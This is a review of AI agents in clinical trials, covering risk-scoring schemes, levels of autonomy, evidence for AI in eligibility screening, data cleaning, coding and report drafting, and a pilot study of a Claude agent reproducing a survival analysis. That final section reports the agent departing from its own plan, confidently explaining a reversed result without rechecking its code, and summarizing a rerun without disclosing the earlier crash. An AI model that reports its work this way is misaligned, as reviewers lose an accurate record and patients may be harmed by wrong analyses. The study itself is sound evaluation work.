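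Burugupalli and colleagues apply this scoring method to an epidemiology agent based on a system built at AstraZeneca. One component plans the work, another defines the patient group, a third runs the statistics with fixed analytical tools, and a fourth writes the report. People approve the research question, the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report. The base risk is 8 because the agent plans and carries out its own sequence of steps. Reversibility is 1.0 because analysts can reject and rerun the analysis, and transparency is 1.0 because the agent leaves a record that others can reproduce. Patient impact is 1.25 because the results could indirectly influence which trials the company runs. The score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which is high.

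The table adds their other three examples. It also has three calculations that are this reference's own, for tasks they did not score.

| Agent | Calculation | Score | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology analysis | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 | 10 | High | VITAL |
| Site selection | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 | 6.9 | Moderate | VITAL |
| Advice on slow enrolment | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 | 11.7 | High | VITAL |
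| Trial design options | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 30.4 | Very high | VITAL |
| Automatic reminders to sites | 7 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 7 | Moderate | This reference |
| Eligibility recommendations | 5 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.5 | 11.7 | High | This reference |
| Summaries used directly in care | 2 × 1 × 1 × 3 | 6 | Very high (moderate by score) | This reference |

The reminder agent emails hospitals about overdue data queries. It acts without asking for approval, so its base risk is fairly high, but a mistaken reminder wastes only a few minutes of a coordinator's time.

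Suppose the summariser collects a participant's overnight symptoms and laboratory results for a physician who is about to decide on the next dose. If it omits a falling platelet count, the participant could bleed. Yet it scores 6, less than the reminder agent. Even with the worst ratings for reversibility and transparency, it would score only 13.5, which is still in the high band. Without the minimum category, an agent that only summarises could never be rated very high, however much depended on the summary.

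The eligibility agent has the same score as the agent that advises on slow enrolment. But the enrolment agent might suggest adding another hospital to the trial, while the eligibility agent might suggest giving a blood thinner to someone who already bleeds easily. Multiplying the ratings can hide such differences, so the assessor should keep the individual ratings next to the total.

### How far to trust the score

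Burugupalli and colleagues call the multipliers illustrative and say they did not derive them from data. When they recalculated their four examples with somewhat larger multipliers, every category stayed the same. With smaller ones (1.1 and 1.25 in place of 1.25 and 1.5), three agents dropped a category. The epidemiology agent fell to 8.8 and the enrolment agent to 8.0, both moderate, and the trial design agent fell to 17.6, which is high. The site selection agent always scored lowest and the trial design agent highest.

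The method is therefore better at picking out the extremes than at assigning the categories that determine how much testing a company does. Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that each organisation should calibrate the multipliers and thresholds for itself. This is sensible, but it also allows a company in a hurry to pick numbers that require less testing. Fixing the numbers before anyone scores an agent would make that harder.

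Assessors can also disagree about the ratings. The ladder uses ranking hospitals by several signals as an example of A6, but the site selection agent, which does this, received 5.5. It also received 1.0 for patient impact. The enrolment agent received 1.25, partly because its advice could affect who gets access to the trial, but the choice of hospitals affects access too. An assessor who raised both ratings for the site selection agent would arrive at 9.4, which is still moderate but close to the threshold.

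Nobody has yet measured how often independent assessors using VITAL agree. Burugupalli and colleagues plan a study of 12 to 18 months, covering three to five agents at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and possibly other organisations. It may measure agreement between assessors, how long they take to decide, and the share of predefined failures that their tests detect. The researchers also suggest making some changes to an agent that should affect its risk and some that should not, then checking whether assessors who don't know which are which adjust their ratings correctly. AstraZeneca funded VITAL, and both AstraZeneca and IQVIA helped to develop it, so a study by outsiders would be more convincing.

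Some problems would remain even if assessors agreed. Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that the factors interact, so poor transparency matters more when an action is hard to reverse than when the output is only advice. Their definition of reversibility also combines how easily people can detect an error with how easily they can correct it. A wrong platelet count is easy to correct but also easy to overlook, so a team should rate ease of detection and ease of correction separately.

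The ladder is also hard to reconcile with the rule that human review should not lower the score, because levels A5 and A6 assume that a person makes the decision. If an investigator approves every recommendation without reading it, an agent rated A5 works more like one at A7, although the software has not changed.

### Other scales of autonomy

The *npj Digital Medicine* perspective proposes a simpler hierarchy of five levels of automation that researchers can apply to the stages of a study. The lower levels cover tightly supervised tasks, and the higher ones give the AI more autonomy. Researchers could use this hierarchy without calculating anything. But the level of autonomy does not by itself indicate how much harm an error would do. A summary for an internal seminar and one that guides a dose may involve the same autonomy. VITAL includes the consequences for patients in its rating, whereas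 the perspective separately says that meaningful human oversight remains essential in high-stakes clinical work.

Liu and Liu also define five levels, for AI in patient care: informational support (A0), advice (A1), execution that a person confirms (A2), bounded delegated action (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4). These labels are easy to confuse with those in VITAL, where A2 means a summary. From A2 upwards, the system prepares actions that are ready to carry out. Up to and including A2, a person must give explicit, informed approval in each case, but from A3 the system can act without it. The step from A2 to A3 is therefore the change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, as those terms were used earlier.

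VITAL's ladder goes straight from recommending an action to executing it, with no level for an agent that prepares an action and waits for approval. An agent that completes the enrolment form and leaves the investigator only a button to press does more than recommend, because accepting its suggestion takes less effort than questioning it. An assessor using VITAL could place such an agent between the two levels, at 6.5.

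These scales have not been validated either. Liu and Liu say independent evaluation must still establish whether people classify systems consistently. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* has its own five levels, which came from a literature review and discussion among its authors. It describes them as "not a validated numerical risk score".

### Setting autonomy and review

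A VITAL category indicates how thoroughly to test an agent, but the team still has to decide what the agent may do. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* links each level of risk to a form of oversight. The system may flag a missing appointment by itself, as long as the action is logged and a clinician can override it. A clinician has to confirm a suggestion that a kidney test is overdue. Diagnosis and medication changes require a human in the loop, and people are in command in emergencies.

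A trial team can do something similar with the answers about checking, undoing and harm. The table shows one reasonable result for the anticoagulant trial.

| Task | What someone can check it against | Until when an error is easy to undo | Who could be harmed | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind sites of overdue queries | List of open queries | Nearly always | Hardly anyone | Agent acts alone, and a person watches for failures |
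| Copy platelet counts | Laboratory reports | Until someone relies on the count | Participants | Agent copies, and a person checks any count used to judge eligibility |
| Suggest eligible patients | Hospital records and the protocol | Until the first dose | Participants and patients passed over | Investigator decides on each patient, and someone samples the rejected ones |
| Write the main analysis program | Statistical analysis plan | Until someone acts on the results | Future patients | Independent check before anyone uses the results |
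| Judge whether the drug caused a bleed | Medical evidence, but often no definite answer | Until someone acts on the judgement | Participants and future patients | Physician judges, and the agent may gather the records |

The arrangement can change over time. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends setting the criteria for escalation before a tool runs automatically, possibly after a period with a human on the loop. For the reminder agent, a coordinator could read every message for the first month and note which ones a person should have handled. Liu and Liu stress that greater autonomy is optional, so a team may keep approving each action. They propose controls for withholding, reducing or suspending an agent's authority when the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

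The team also has to repeat the rating when the task changes. Burugupalli and colleagues would reconsider the epidemiology agent if, for example, it gained permission to change data or began to influence eligibility. Even a change that looks minor can raise the risk level. If a sponsor lets the reminder agent answer sites' questions about who is eligible, patient impact rises from 1.0 to 1.5. With nothing else changed, the score rises from 7 to 10.5, which moves the agent from moderate to high risk.

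## Routine tasks agents can take over, and how well they do them

A team can use a risk rating to decide how closely to supervise an agent, but the rating doesn't measure how well the agent does the task. Researchers have run controlled comparisons for searching patient records and for cleaning trial data. Two other common tasks are coding side effects and drugs to standard dictionaries, and drafting study documents. For these, the more careful measurements come from similar work in hospitals.

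Most of these studies tested tools rather than agents. A tool does one step, such as answering a fixed list of questions about a patient's record, and returns the result to a person. An agent might do better because it can search again, or worse because early mistakes carry over into later steps. It also matters whether a study measured time or accuracy, since AI can improve one without changing the other.

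### Searching records for possible participants

A coordinator who looks for anticoagulant trial candidates by hand turns the protocol's criteria into questions and searches each patient's laboratory results, scan reports and doctors' notes for the answers. She marks each criterion as met, not met or unclear, and passes a shortlist to the investigator. AI can do most of the reading and propose an answer for each criterion. A person still has to settle the unclear ones, and the investigator decides who is eligible.

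In a randomised trial published in *Nature Communications*, research staff reviewed hundreds of existing records of cancer patients, either alone or with AI support. Parikh, in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, reports an accuracy of 76% with AI and 71% without. The difference was statistically significant, but about a quarter of the assessments were wrong even with AI.

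The benefit varied a lot between criteria. Accuracy rose from 81% to 91% for biomarkers, which in cancer are often molecular features of the tumour that help doctors choose a drug. But staff did worse with AI than without it on performance status, a score of how well a patient manages daily activities.

The AI saved no time, as staff in both groups needed about 37 minutes per record. Parikh, an oncologist who co-led the trial, thinks that staff with AI spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's answers. This would help explain why the combination did best even though the AI alone was less accurate than the staff, as Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports. But staff tended to follow the AI where it was badly wrong, and where it was right they sometimes overruled it and ended up less accurate than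 the AI alone. A site could therefore use AI for biomarkers and leave performance status to its staff, but it would first have to measure its tool's accuracy on its own records.

The trial used retrospective records, so it measured how accurately staff read them, not whether more patients joined a study. Winship Cancer Institute mentions an estimate that a busy cancer centre could screen 10 to 20 additional patients per week. Reviews took as long as before, so those patients would have to come from fewer mistakes, and nobody has yet counted them. Mendel.ai funded the trial, which took place at one centre, but the institute says the company had no role in the design or analysis.

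A second trial did follow patients through to enrolment. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a test of RECTIFIER, a tool that uses a language model to check notes and other parts of a patient's record against a study's criteria. The researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening with RECTIFIER or by staff alone. Over a set period, screening with RECTIFIER found 458 eligible patients and staff alone found 284, or 20.4% and 12.7% of their groups according to HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*. Random assignment should have put about the same number of eligible patients in both groups, so staff working alone must have missed many or not reached them in time.

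In the RECTIFIER group, 35 patients joined the heart failure study, compared with 19 in the other group. In both groups, 7% to 8% of eligible patients joined, so the gain came from finding more eligible patients rather than patients more willing to take part. The staff who phoned the patients did not know which method had found them.

This is the best evidence that AI can speed up recruitment, but staff reviewed only the records that RECTIFIER accepted, and only briefly. A hospital cannot know how many eligible patients the tool passes over unless someone also reads a sample of the rejected records. The researchers found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the patients who enrolled through each method, but with 54 patients in total they could have detected only large ones. Three of the researchers hold equity in a company called AIwithCare.

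Better information about patients does not always increase trial enrolment. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025) randomised 20,707 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. When AI models found signs in a patient's scan reports that the cancer was growing and that the patient would soon change treatment, the patient's oncologist received an email listing trials that matched the tumour's genetic profile. In the group with emails, 2.20% of patients joined a trial, compared with 2.03% in the group without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

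For half of the patients in the email group, a research assistant read the medical record before each email went out. The assistant withheld 269 of 1,158 emails, or 23%. The AI models had made a mistake in only 46 of these cases. Far more often, the patient had uncontrolled brain metastases or no measurable tumour, which rule people out of many trials but were not things the models were built to look for. An agent that screens patients can fail in the same way if its list of questions is incomplete, even if it answers each one correctly.

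*From matching to facilitation*, a commentary on this trial, concludes that more accurate matching alone is unlikely to change enrolment much. The RECTIFIER result seems to contradict this. The difference may be that someone phoned every eligible patient in that trial, whereas at Dana-Farber an oncologist received an email and had to take the next step. The two trials also dealt with different diseases, so this explanation is plausible but not established. A hospital that introduces an AI search should in any case make sure that somebody has time to call the patients on the list.

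Older figures for this task look better. TrialGPT, a 2024 system that uses a language model to match patients to trials, judged individual criteria with 87.3% accuracy and reduced screening time by 42.6% in a user study. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* cautions that nobody has yet shown such gains in routine work at sites. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues have since adapted TrialGPT for screening in real-world conditions (*Translating evidence into practice*, 2026).

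The 87.3% is not directly comparable with the 76% in Parikh's trial, because accuracy depends on the records, the criteria and whoever decides the right answer. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, two oncologists independently judged each pair of patient and trial, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared three language models' answers with these judgments. A hospital that wants to test an agent on its own records needs a similar set of judgments, which takes its doctors a fair amount of work to produce.

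All of these systems return an answer and stop. The workflow in Kern (2026), *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, is closer to an agent. Existing systems often set aside patients with missing or uncertain information for later review, while TrialTriage is meant to resolve the uncertainty during screening. Kern tested it on synthetic cases, which can show that the workflow runs but provide little evidence of how it would handle the gaps and contradictions in a real record.

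### Cleaning data and raising queries

The automatic checks in a trial database catch a missing date or an impossible platelet count, but other problems have to be found by reading the entries. Suppose a site records a participant's nosebleed as mild, but the free-text description mentions a blood transfusion. A data manager or medical reviewer has to notice the conflict and send the site a query. The site's coordinator checks the hospital record and answers, and the reviewer closes the query or asks again.

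*Implementation of AI for Future Clinical Data Review* (Abbidi and Gali, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis that found 21,104 queries in an average trial. People raised 7,560 of them manually, at about €150 each, for a total of more than €1.1 million. *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns* (Buntz, 2026) reports that phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede approval, collected an average of about 5.96 million data points in 2025, up from 3.56 million in 2020.

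AI can read the free text alongside the coded fields, put the most suspicious entries first and draft the query. The reviewer decides which discrepancies are real, but only the site can establish what happened to the patient.

The most detailed comparison comes from a vendor. *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning* (Purri, Patel and Deurell, 2025) tested the vendor's product, Octozi, which combines a language model adapted to trial data with rules developed with expert reviewers. Ten experienced reviewers worked for 30 minutes with a spreadsheet and then for 30 minutes with Octozi, on different data of similar difficulty. The patients were synthetic, assembled from the records of a real phase 3 cancer trial. The researchers planted errors in 10% of the data points, such as a drug that did not suit the side effect it was meant to treat.

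The table combines the results of all ten reviewers. The numbers of correct decisions and missed errors follow from the published totals and rates.

| | Spreadsheet | Octozi |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 75 | 224 |
| Correct decisions | 34 | 205 |
| False alarms | 36 | 7 |
| Missed errors | 5 | 12 |
| Share of decisions that were wrong | 54.7% | 8.5% |
| Share of real errors missed | 15% | 11% |

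With Octozi, the reviewers made three times as many decisions and were right about twice as often, so they made six times as many correct decisions. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. This is valuable because each one sends a coordinator back to a hospital record for nothing. But a missed error is usually worse for patients, and the share of real errors that reviewers missed fell only from 15% to 11%. Reviewers missed so few errors in either session that this difference could be due to chance.

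The language model and rules on their own found 97.5% of the planted errors, but 23% of their flags were false alarms. The reviewers using Octozi found 89%, and 7% of their flags were false alarms. If the two tests are comparable, the reviewers dismissed most of the false alarms but also some real errors. Parikh's staff also overruled correct answers.

There are several reasons to doubt the factor of six. Everyone used the spreadsheet first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The reviewers had a ten-minute briefing before the spreadsheet session, but live demonstrations and practice on data with known errors before the Octozi session. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, warns that planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect errors. However, Purri and colleagues cite industry data in which about half of medical reviewers' queries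 led to no change, so the poor result with the spreadsheet is less suspicious than it looks. A large reduction in false alarms is believable, but the size of the gain in a real trial is unknown.

Purri and colleagues also estimate that Octozi would save $5.1 million in a large cancer trial. Of this, $4.4 million depends on finishing the database five days sooner. An expert panel considered that speedup realistic, but the experiment did not test it.

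Data cleaning can also do damage when a system removes a value that is unusual but correct. If a participant's platelet count falls from 180 to 57 within a week, the second number may be a typing error or the first sign of a dangerous side effect. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) presents an experiment that accounts for this. The researchers added known errors to three datasets, one of them a set of health records, and also added plausible cases that a system should leave alone. This let them measure how many errors each system found and repaired, and how many valid values it preserved. A sponsor should test its own agent the same way, because an agent that deletes every outlier would get an excellent score for finding errors.

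For the same reason, a cleaning agent should raise queries rather than edit the data. Good Clinical Practice restricts changes to what an investigator entered, and Abbidi and Gali propose a design in which the agent cannot edit the live database on its own. They also warn that an agent's performance can change during a trial, since new sites, laboratories and protocol amendments change the data it receives. After such a change, the team can rerun the agent on a fixed set of old cases to check whether it still gives the right answers.

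Many of the other figures for data cleaning come from vendors or from models of future savings. Saama's product page *Detection that never sleeps* puts the time to generate a query at about 3 minutes with its software and about 30 without. Clinical Research News' *Is Agentic AI The 'Next Leap Forward' for Clinical Trial Data Management?* (2026) cites modelling in which several agents, working with human reviewers and biostatisticians, raise productivity in data programming and management by 60%. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports that Tufts University researchers modelled Medable's monitoring agent and estimated a net benefit of up to $565 million for a cancer drug with 50 uses. They used data from actual use as well as industry benchmarks, but a financial model cannot replace a comparison between trials with and without the agent.

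*Counting the Bandages* recommends timing both groups instead of asking people how much time they saved. In a study by the research organisation METR, software developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. The paper also recommends that someone check the finished work without knowing which group produced it. A sponsor could ask a vendor for both the timings and the results of this blind check.

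### Coding side effects and drugs

Trial sites describe side effects in their own words. One writes "nosebleed", another "bleeding from nose, on and off", and a third "epistaxis", the medical term. A coder assigns each description to a term in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so that they can be counted together. Coders handle drugs similarly, using a dictionary called WHODrug. The coder searches for the closest entry, asks the site about vague descriptions such as "bleeding", and usually has someone else review the choices.

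The coder picks an entry at the lowest of MedDRA's five levels, and the dictionary links that entry to a "preferred term" and then to three increasingly broad groups. Safety tables generally count preferred terms, so the coder's choice can change what they show. If a participant taking an anticoagulant has a stomach bleed that leads to anaemia and the coder records only the anaemia, the drug appears slightly safer than it is.

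AI can propose a term for each description and leave the coder to confirm it. This involves little planning, so a simple tool may do as well as an agent. *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (2024) compared ALIGN, a language model system, with a simpler method that looks up similar dictionary entries and lets the model choose among them. ALIGN correctly coded 86.7% of medical history entries from people with rheumatoid arthritis and 90.2% of those from people with lupus. The simpler method coded 87.2% and 89.6% correctly. Both did better than a language model without the lookup.

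These percentages are for the middle level of MedDRA, the most specific level the researchers tested. Choosing the right preferred term is harder because several belong to the same middle-level group. The study is two years old and used a small, inexpensive model, so current models may well do better. More recently, *How to leverage AI for high quality clinical trials*, from the vendor CluePoints, describes the company's coding model as "more than 90% accurate".

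At 90% accuracy, a trial with 5,000 entries would have 500 with the wrong term, and none of them would look like a mistake, because every term in the dictionary is valid. A coder who only checks whether a suggestion seems reasonable will accept many of them. Sorting the entries by term and reading all the original descriptions under each one helps, since an odd description is easier to spot among twenty similar ones. A second coder can also choose terms for a sample of entries without seeing the AI's suggestions.

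Some choices depend on information outside the description. Aspirin can be taken as a painkiller or to prevent clots, and the standard drug classification has a separate code for each use. In the anticoagulant trial, the coder needs to know which participants take aspirin to prevent clots, because this adds to their risk of bleeding. An agent could look up the reason elsewhere in the database. This is one of the few coding tasks where it might have an advantage over a tool given only the drug's name.

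The randomised evidence on coding with and without AI comes from hospitals. *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia* (2024) describes a crossover trial in Norway and Sweden, in which participants coded texts both with and without a tool called Easy-ICD. They used the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use to record diagnoses. The tool reduced the median coding time for long, complex texts by 123 seconds, or 46%. It saved no significant time on short, simple texts, and it did not significantly improve accuracy on either.

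This is the reverse of Parikh's result, where accuracy improved but time did not. Many descriptions of side effects in a trial are only a few words long, so they are more like the simple texts than the complex ones. A sponsor therefore can't assume it will save 46%.

### Drafting study documents

A medical writer prepares a clinical study report from a template, the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and the finished tables. She describes how the team ran the trial, puts the results into words, and writes a short account, called a narrative, of each death and serious side effect. A colleague checks the numbers in the text against the tables. Physicians and statisticians discuss what the results mean, and the sponsor approves the final version. An agent can fill in the template, turn tables into sentences and draft the narratives, but people still interpret the results and approve the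 report.

The evidence here comes from related tasks, such as extracting information from a protocol, which a writer has to do before describing the trial. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 research coordinators each worked on two protocols, correcting a spreadsheet filled in by AI for one and starting with an empty spreadsheet for the other. Across 97 tasks, the coordinators were faster with AI, and the researchers describe the effect as medium to large. The study is small, but it compared each coordinator's work with and without AI, so differences in skill between coordinators cannot explain the result.

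The other related task is writing clinical notes. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, which the doctor then signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from the same 142 consultations, some real and some scripted. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes.

The audit relied heavily on AI. Repeated searches produced 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to examine. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained. This procedure probably removed some real errors too. However, none of the scribes had access to the patient's record, which would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%.

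Many of the failures concerned allergies and medication. Another kind, which may be more instructive for trials, occurred after some telephone consultations, when the scribes recorded what the patient had said as findings of a physical examination that never took place. An agent that drafts narratives could make the same mistake. Narratives often mention an examination, so a sentence about a normal one would look right to a reader even if the investigator had recorded no examination.

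A draft of a study report should be easier to check than a record of a consultation, because its numbers come from finished tables and software can automatically compare them with the text. The draft is likely to contain the same kinds of mistakes that scribes make, but the scribes' error rate is not an estimate of how many.

Omissions are harder to find than inventions. A reviewer who traces every sentence of a draft back to its source will discover an examination that never happened, but not a serious side effect that the draft leaves out. To find that omission, she has to start with the list of serious side effects and look for each one in the draft. Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23.1% of errors, while other published audits put the share between 54% and 86%. Fox and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the audits count, so a vendor's claim of few omissions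 means little unless the vendor explains how they were looked for.

Two Medable executives write in Applied Clinical Trials' *Setting the Limits of Autonomy with Autonomous Agents for Clinical Research* (2025) that agents can prepare progress reports and standard summaries of interim safety data with minimal human intervention, but that regulatory documents and reports of serious side effects need human experts. This seems reasonable for progress reports but not for safety summaries, because the people who decide whether a trial can safely continue may rely on those summaries. If a summary for an anticoagulant trial leaves out two of five stomach bleeds, they may let the trial continue when they would otherwise have stopped it.

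The table lists a typical error for each task and a check that can find it.

| Task | Best evidence | Typical error | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching records | Two randomised trials: accuracy of 76% with AI and 71% without (Parikh), and 458 eligible patients found with AI and 284 without (Mass General Brigham) | Misreads a criterion, or overlooks a reason for exclusion that nobody told it to look for | Compare accepted patients with the original record and the full protocol, and read a sample of rejected patients |
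| Cleaning data | Vendor's experiment with ten reviewers and planted errors: 8.5% of decisions wrong with AI and 54.7% without (Purri and colleagues) | Flags correct data, or treats a true but unusual value as an error | Compare flagged values with the hospital record, and test the agent on data with both planted errors and unusual true values |
| Coding side effects and drugs | Accuracy of 87% to 90% at the middle level of MedDRA (ALIGN), and 46% less time for complex hospital texts with no significant gain in accuracy (Easy-ICD) | Chooses a valid term that does not fit the description | Read all descriptions under each term together, and have a second coder choose terms for a sample independently |
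| Drafting documents | Related tasks only: faster extraction from protocols, and failures in 31.3% of notes by AI scribes (Fox and colleagues) | Invents a plausible detail, or leaves out an event | Trace each statement to its source, then look for each serious event in the draft |

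## Checking a statistical analysis done by an agent

A mistake in an analysis program is harder to spot than a wrong dictionary term for a side effect, which anyone can catch by reading the term next to the site's description. The program still runs and fills the tables with plausible numbers, and often the only way to find the mistake is to compare the code with the statistical analysis plan. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how an agent makes such mistakes.

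Language models made silent mistakes of this kind before anyone used them as agents. Wang, Danek and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?*, gave six models 293 programming tasks based on 39 published studies. Most models solved 40% to 80% of the easy Python tasks on their first attempt, but only 5% to 15% of the hard ones. Most of the wrong programs still ran. When the models were shown the error messages and test results and allowed up to five more attempts, they solved 20% to 25% of the hard Python tasks. But much of the code they repaired had crashed, and a larger share of the remaining wrong programs ran to the end and gave a wrong answer.

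Those scores are out of date, but today's agents routinely retry in the same way, so their users see few of the crashes and are left with the mistakes that don't cause a crash. The title of the journal version, *Making large language models reliable data science programming copilots for biomedical research* (2026), no longer raises the question of replacement.

### Survival analysis in plain words

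Survival analysis is about the time until an event, which need not be a death. In the anticoagulant trial, the event might be a participant's first serious bleed. Some participants finish the trial without one, and others move away after three months. The statistician can't simply average the times, because she knows only that these people went a certain time without a bleed. Statisticians call such observations censored, and survival methods count each person for as long as the team observed them.

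The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share of people still free of the event at each point in time. Suppose the team is observing 100 participants when two bleed, which leaves 98% free of bleeding. Another 18 then leave the trial. When one of the remaining 80 bleeds, the estimate becomes 98% × 79/80, or 96.8%. The median time is when the estimate falls to 50%.

The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among people who haven't had it yet. A hazard ratio compares two such rates, so a hazard ratio of 2 means that the event occurs twice as fast in one group as in the other. Researchers usually estimate it with a Cox model, which can take in several variables at once:

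hazard = baseline hazard × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here x₁ might be age and x₂ the platelet count. The hazard ratio for one extra unit of x₁ is exp(b₁). The model assumes that each variable's hazard ratio stays the same throughout the follow-up (the proportional hazards assumption).

Concordance measures how well a model ranks people by risk. A pair of participants is concordant if the model gave the higher risk to the one who bled first. Random guessing gets about half of the pairs right, for a concordance of 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

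### The Moorfields experiment

Fu, Keenan and colleagues (2020), in *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years of Anti-Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor*, studied patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London who had neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Doctors treat it with repeated injections into the eye. The data cover 7,802 eyes and 118,255 clinic visits. Sight is measured by the number of letters a patient can read on a chart with five letters to a line. The researchers asked how long an eye took to reach 70 letters, how long it stayed there, and how long it took to decline to 35.

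They also released the data and their R code, so Wu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original study, could compare an agent's results with known ones. Wu's team ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, 27 times between February and July 2026, with three runs for each combination of mode and level of instruction. The three modes were Chat, which is conversational; Code, which writes and runs programs on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom and may choose its own programming language and strategy. At the first level of instruction, the agent received only the data and proposed its own research questions. At the second, it received the aims, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. At the third, it received a detailed plan based on the original paper.

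Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, one failed completely. In the other 17, the median times were nearly identical, and the agent chose suitable methods in all nine plans it wrote itself. In most runs, the numbers in the text also matched the log.

The table shows the results for the first outcome, the time to reach 70 letters. The hazard ratio is for five extra letters at the start of treatment.

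| Instructions | Mode | Eyes included (reference: 5,978) | Hazard ratio (reference: 1.434) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims only | Chat | 5,794 in all three runs | Crashed; 1.44; 1.44 |
| Aims only | Code | 5,794 in all three runs | 1.44; 1.44; 1.44 |
| Aims only | Cowork | 5,978; 5,978; 5,794 | 1.427; 1.329; 1.427 |
| Detailed plan | Chat | 5,978 in all three runs | 1.260; 1.219; 1.430 |
| Detailed plan | Code | 5,978 in all three runs | 1.264; 1.436; 1.430 |
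| Detailed plan | Cowork | 5,978; 5,809; failed | 1.433; 1.261; failed |

In the five runs listed as 1.44, the agent reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 because it had calculated the ratio for one extra letter instead of five. Hazard ratios multiply, so the ratio for five letters is 1.075⁵, or about 1.44. Both figures are correct and describe the same effect. But eye doctors think in lines of five letters, and a reader who mistook 1.075 for the five-letter ratio would conclude that sight at the start hardly matters.

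### What the agent got wrong

In every Chat and Code run that started from the aims alone, the agent left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes (3%). It had used a strict inequality where the reference code did not, as a programmer might write "more than 20%" instead of "20% or more" when excluding participants who missed their doses. The hazard ratio and the median time barely changed, so a reader could not have noticed the missing eyes from those results. When the agent was given the detailed plan, which specified who belonged in the analysis, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes.

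A second mistake concerned the number of injections. In one Cowork run, the agent wrote a plan that explicitly excluded this number from the Cox model, then wrote code that included it. The hazard ratio came out at 1.329 instead of 1.434, so five extra letters appeared to speed up recovery by 33% instead of the reference figure of 43%. Including the number can distort the result because an eye that takes longer to improve gets more injections in the meantime, so the number partly reflects the outcome.

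This was one of the two best plans in the experiment, and both led to bad results. In the other case, the code departed from the plan and crashed. Yet the analysis with the vaguest of the nine plans used the correct set of eyes and produced an accurate hazard ratio. Nine plans are too few to establish that the quality of a plan is unrelated to the quality of the code, but they do show that a reviewer who approves a good plan has not yet learned anything about the program.

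More detailed instructions did not make the hazard ratio more reliable either. When the agent was given only the aims, seven of the eight runs that reported a hazard ratio were close to the reference. With the detailed plan, four of eight were close, and the others were 12% to 15% too low. Wu and colleagues again attribute the errors to the number of injections. The agent followed the plan's data layout but included this number in the model, despite an instruction to leave it out and the reason for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because their table lists the number as at least partly included in all eight runs with the detailed plan, and half of those were still close to the reference.

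The worst run came from Cowork with the detailed plan. The agent wrote its program in Python, although the reference was in R. Analysts often handle variables that change over time by splitting each patient's follow-up into intervals, with one row of data for each. The agent split the follow-up too finely, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. A reviewer who saw only the output would think the model predicts unusually well and would be unlikely to question it.

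In the same run, the agent reported that eyes with better sight at the start kept good sight for a shorter time, when the reverse is true. It called the finding paradoxical and confidently explained it without going back to the code. In another run, it reported that the drug aflibercept helped eyes reach 70 letters sooner than the alternative and concluded that aflibercept was superior. The original study had found no such difference, but this summary, like the first, read like an ordinary result.

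One mistake was in the record rather than the analysis. After the Chat run crashed, the agent corrected the program, ran it again and summarized the second run without mentioning the first. Anyone who reran the script on file would have got a crash instead of the reported result.

The agent also left out checks that a statistician would expect. In the original runs, it never tested the proportional hazards assumption and mentioned it in a plan only once. It was able to run such tests, and did so in nearly every run when the researchers later asked for them.

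A model that has read the original paper may still not notice when its own numbers are off. When asked about the study in separate sessions, the model could give the published figures of 5,978 eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.43, yet the agent reported 5,794 eyes without comment. This is good evidence that the agent computed its results and didn't check them against what it could recall.

### How far to trust these findings

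Wu and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study, using one agent and one dataset that people had already cleaned. They ran each combination three times, which is enough to show what kinds of mistakes an agent can make but too few to estimate error rates reliably. Developers have since released stronger models, so some of these mistakes may have become rare.

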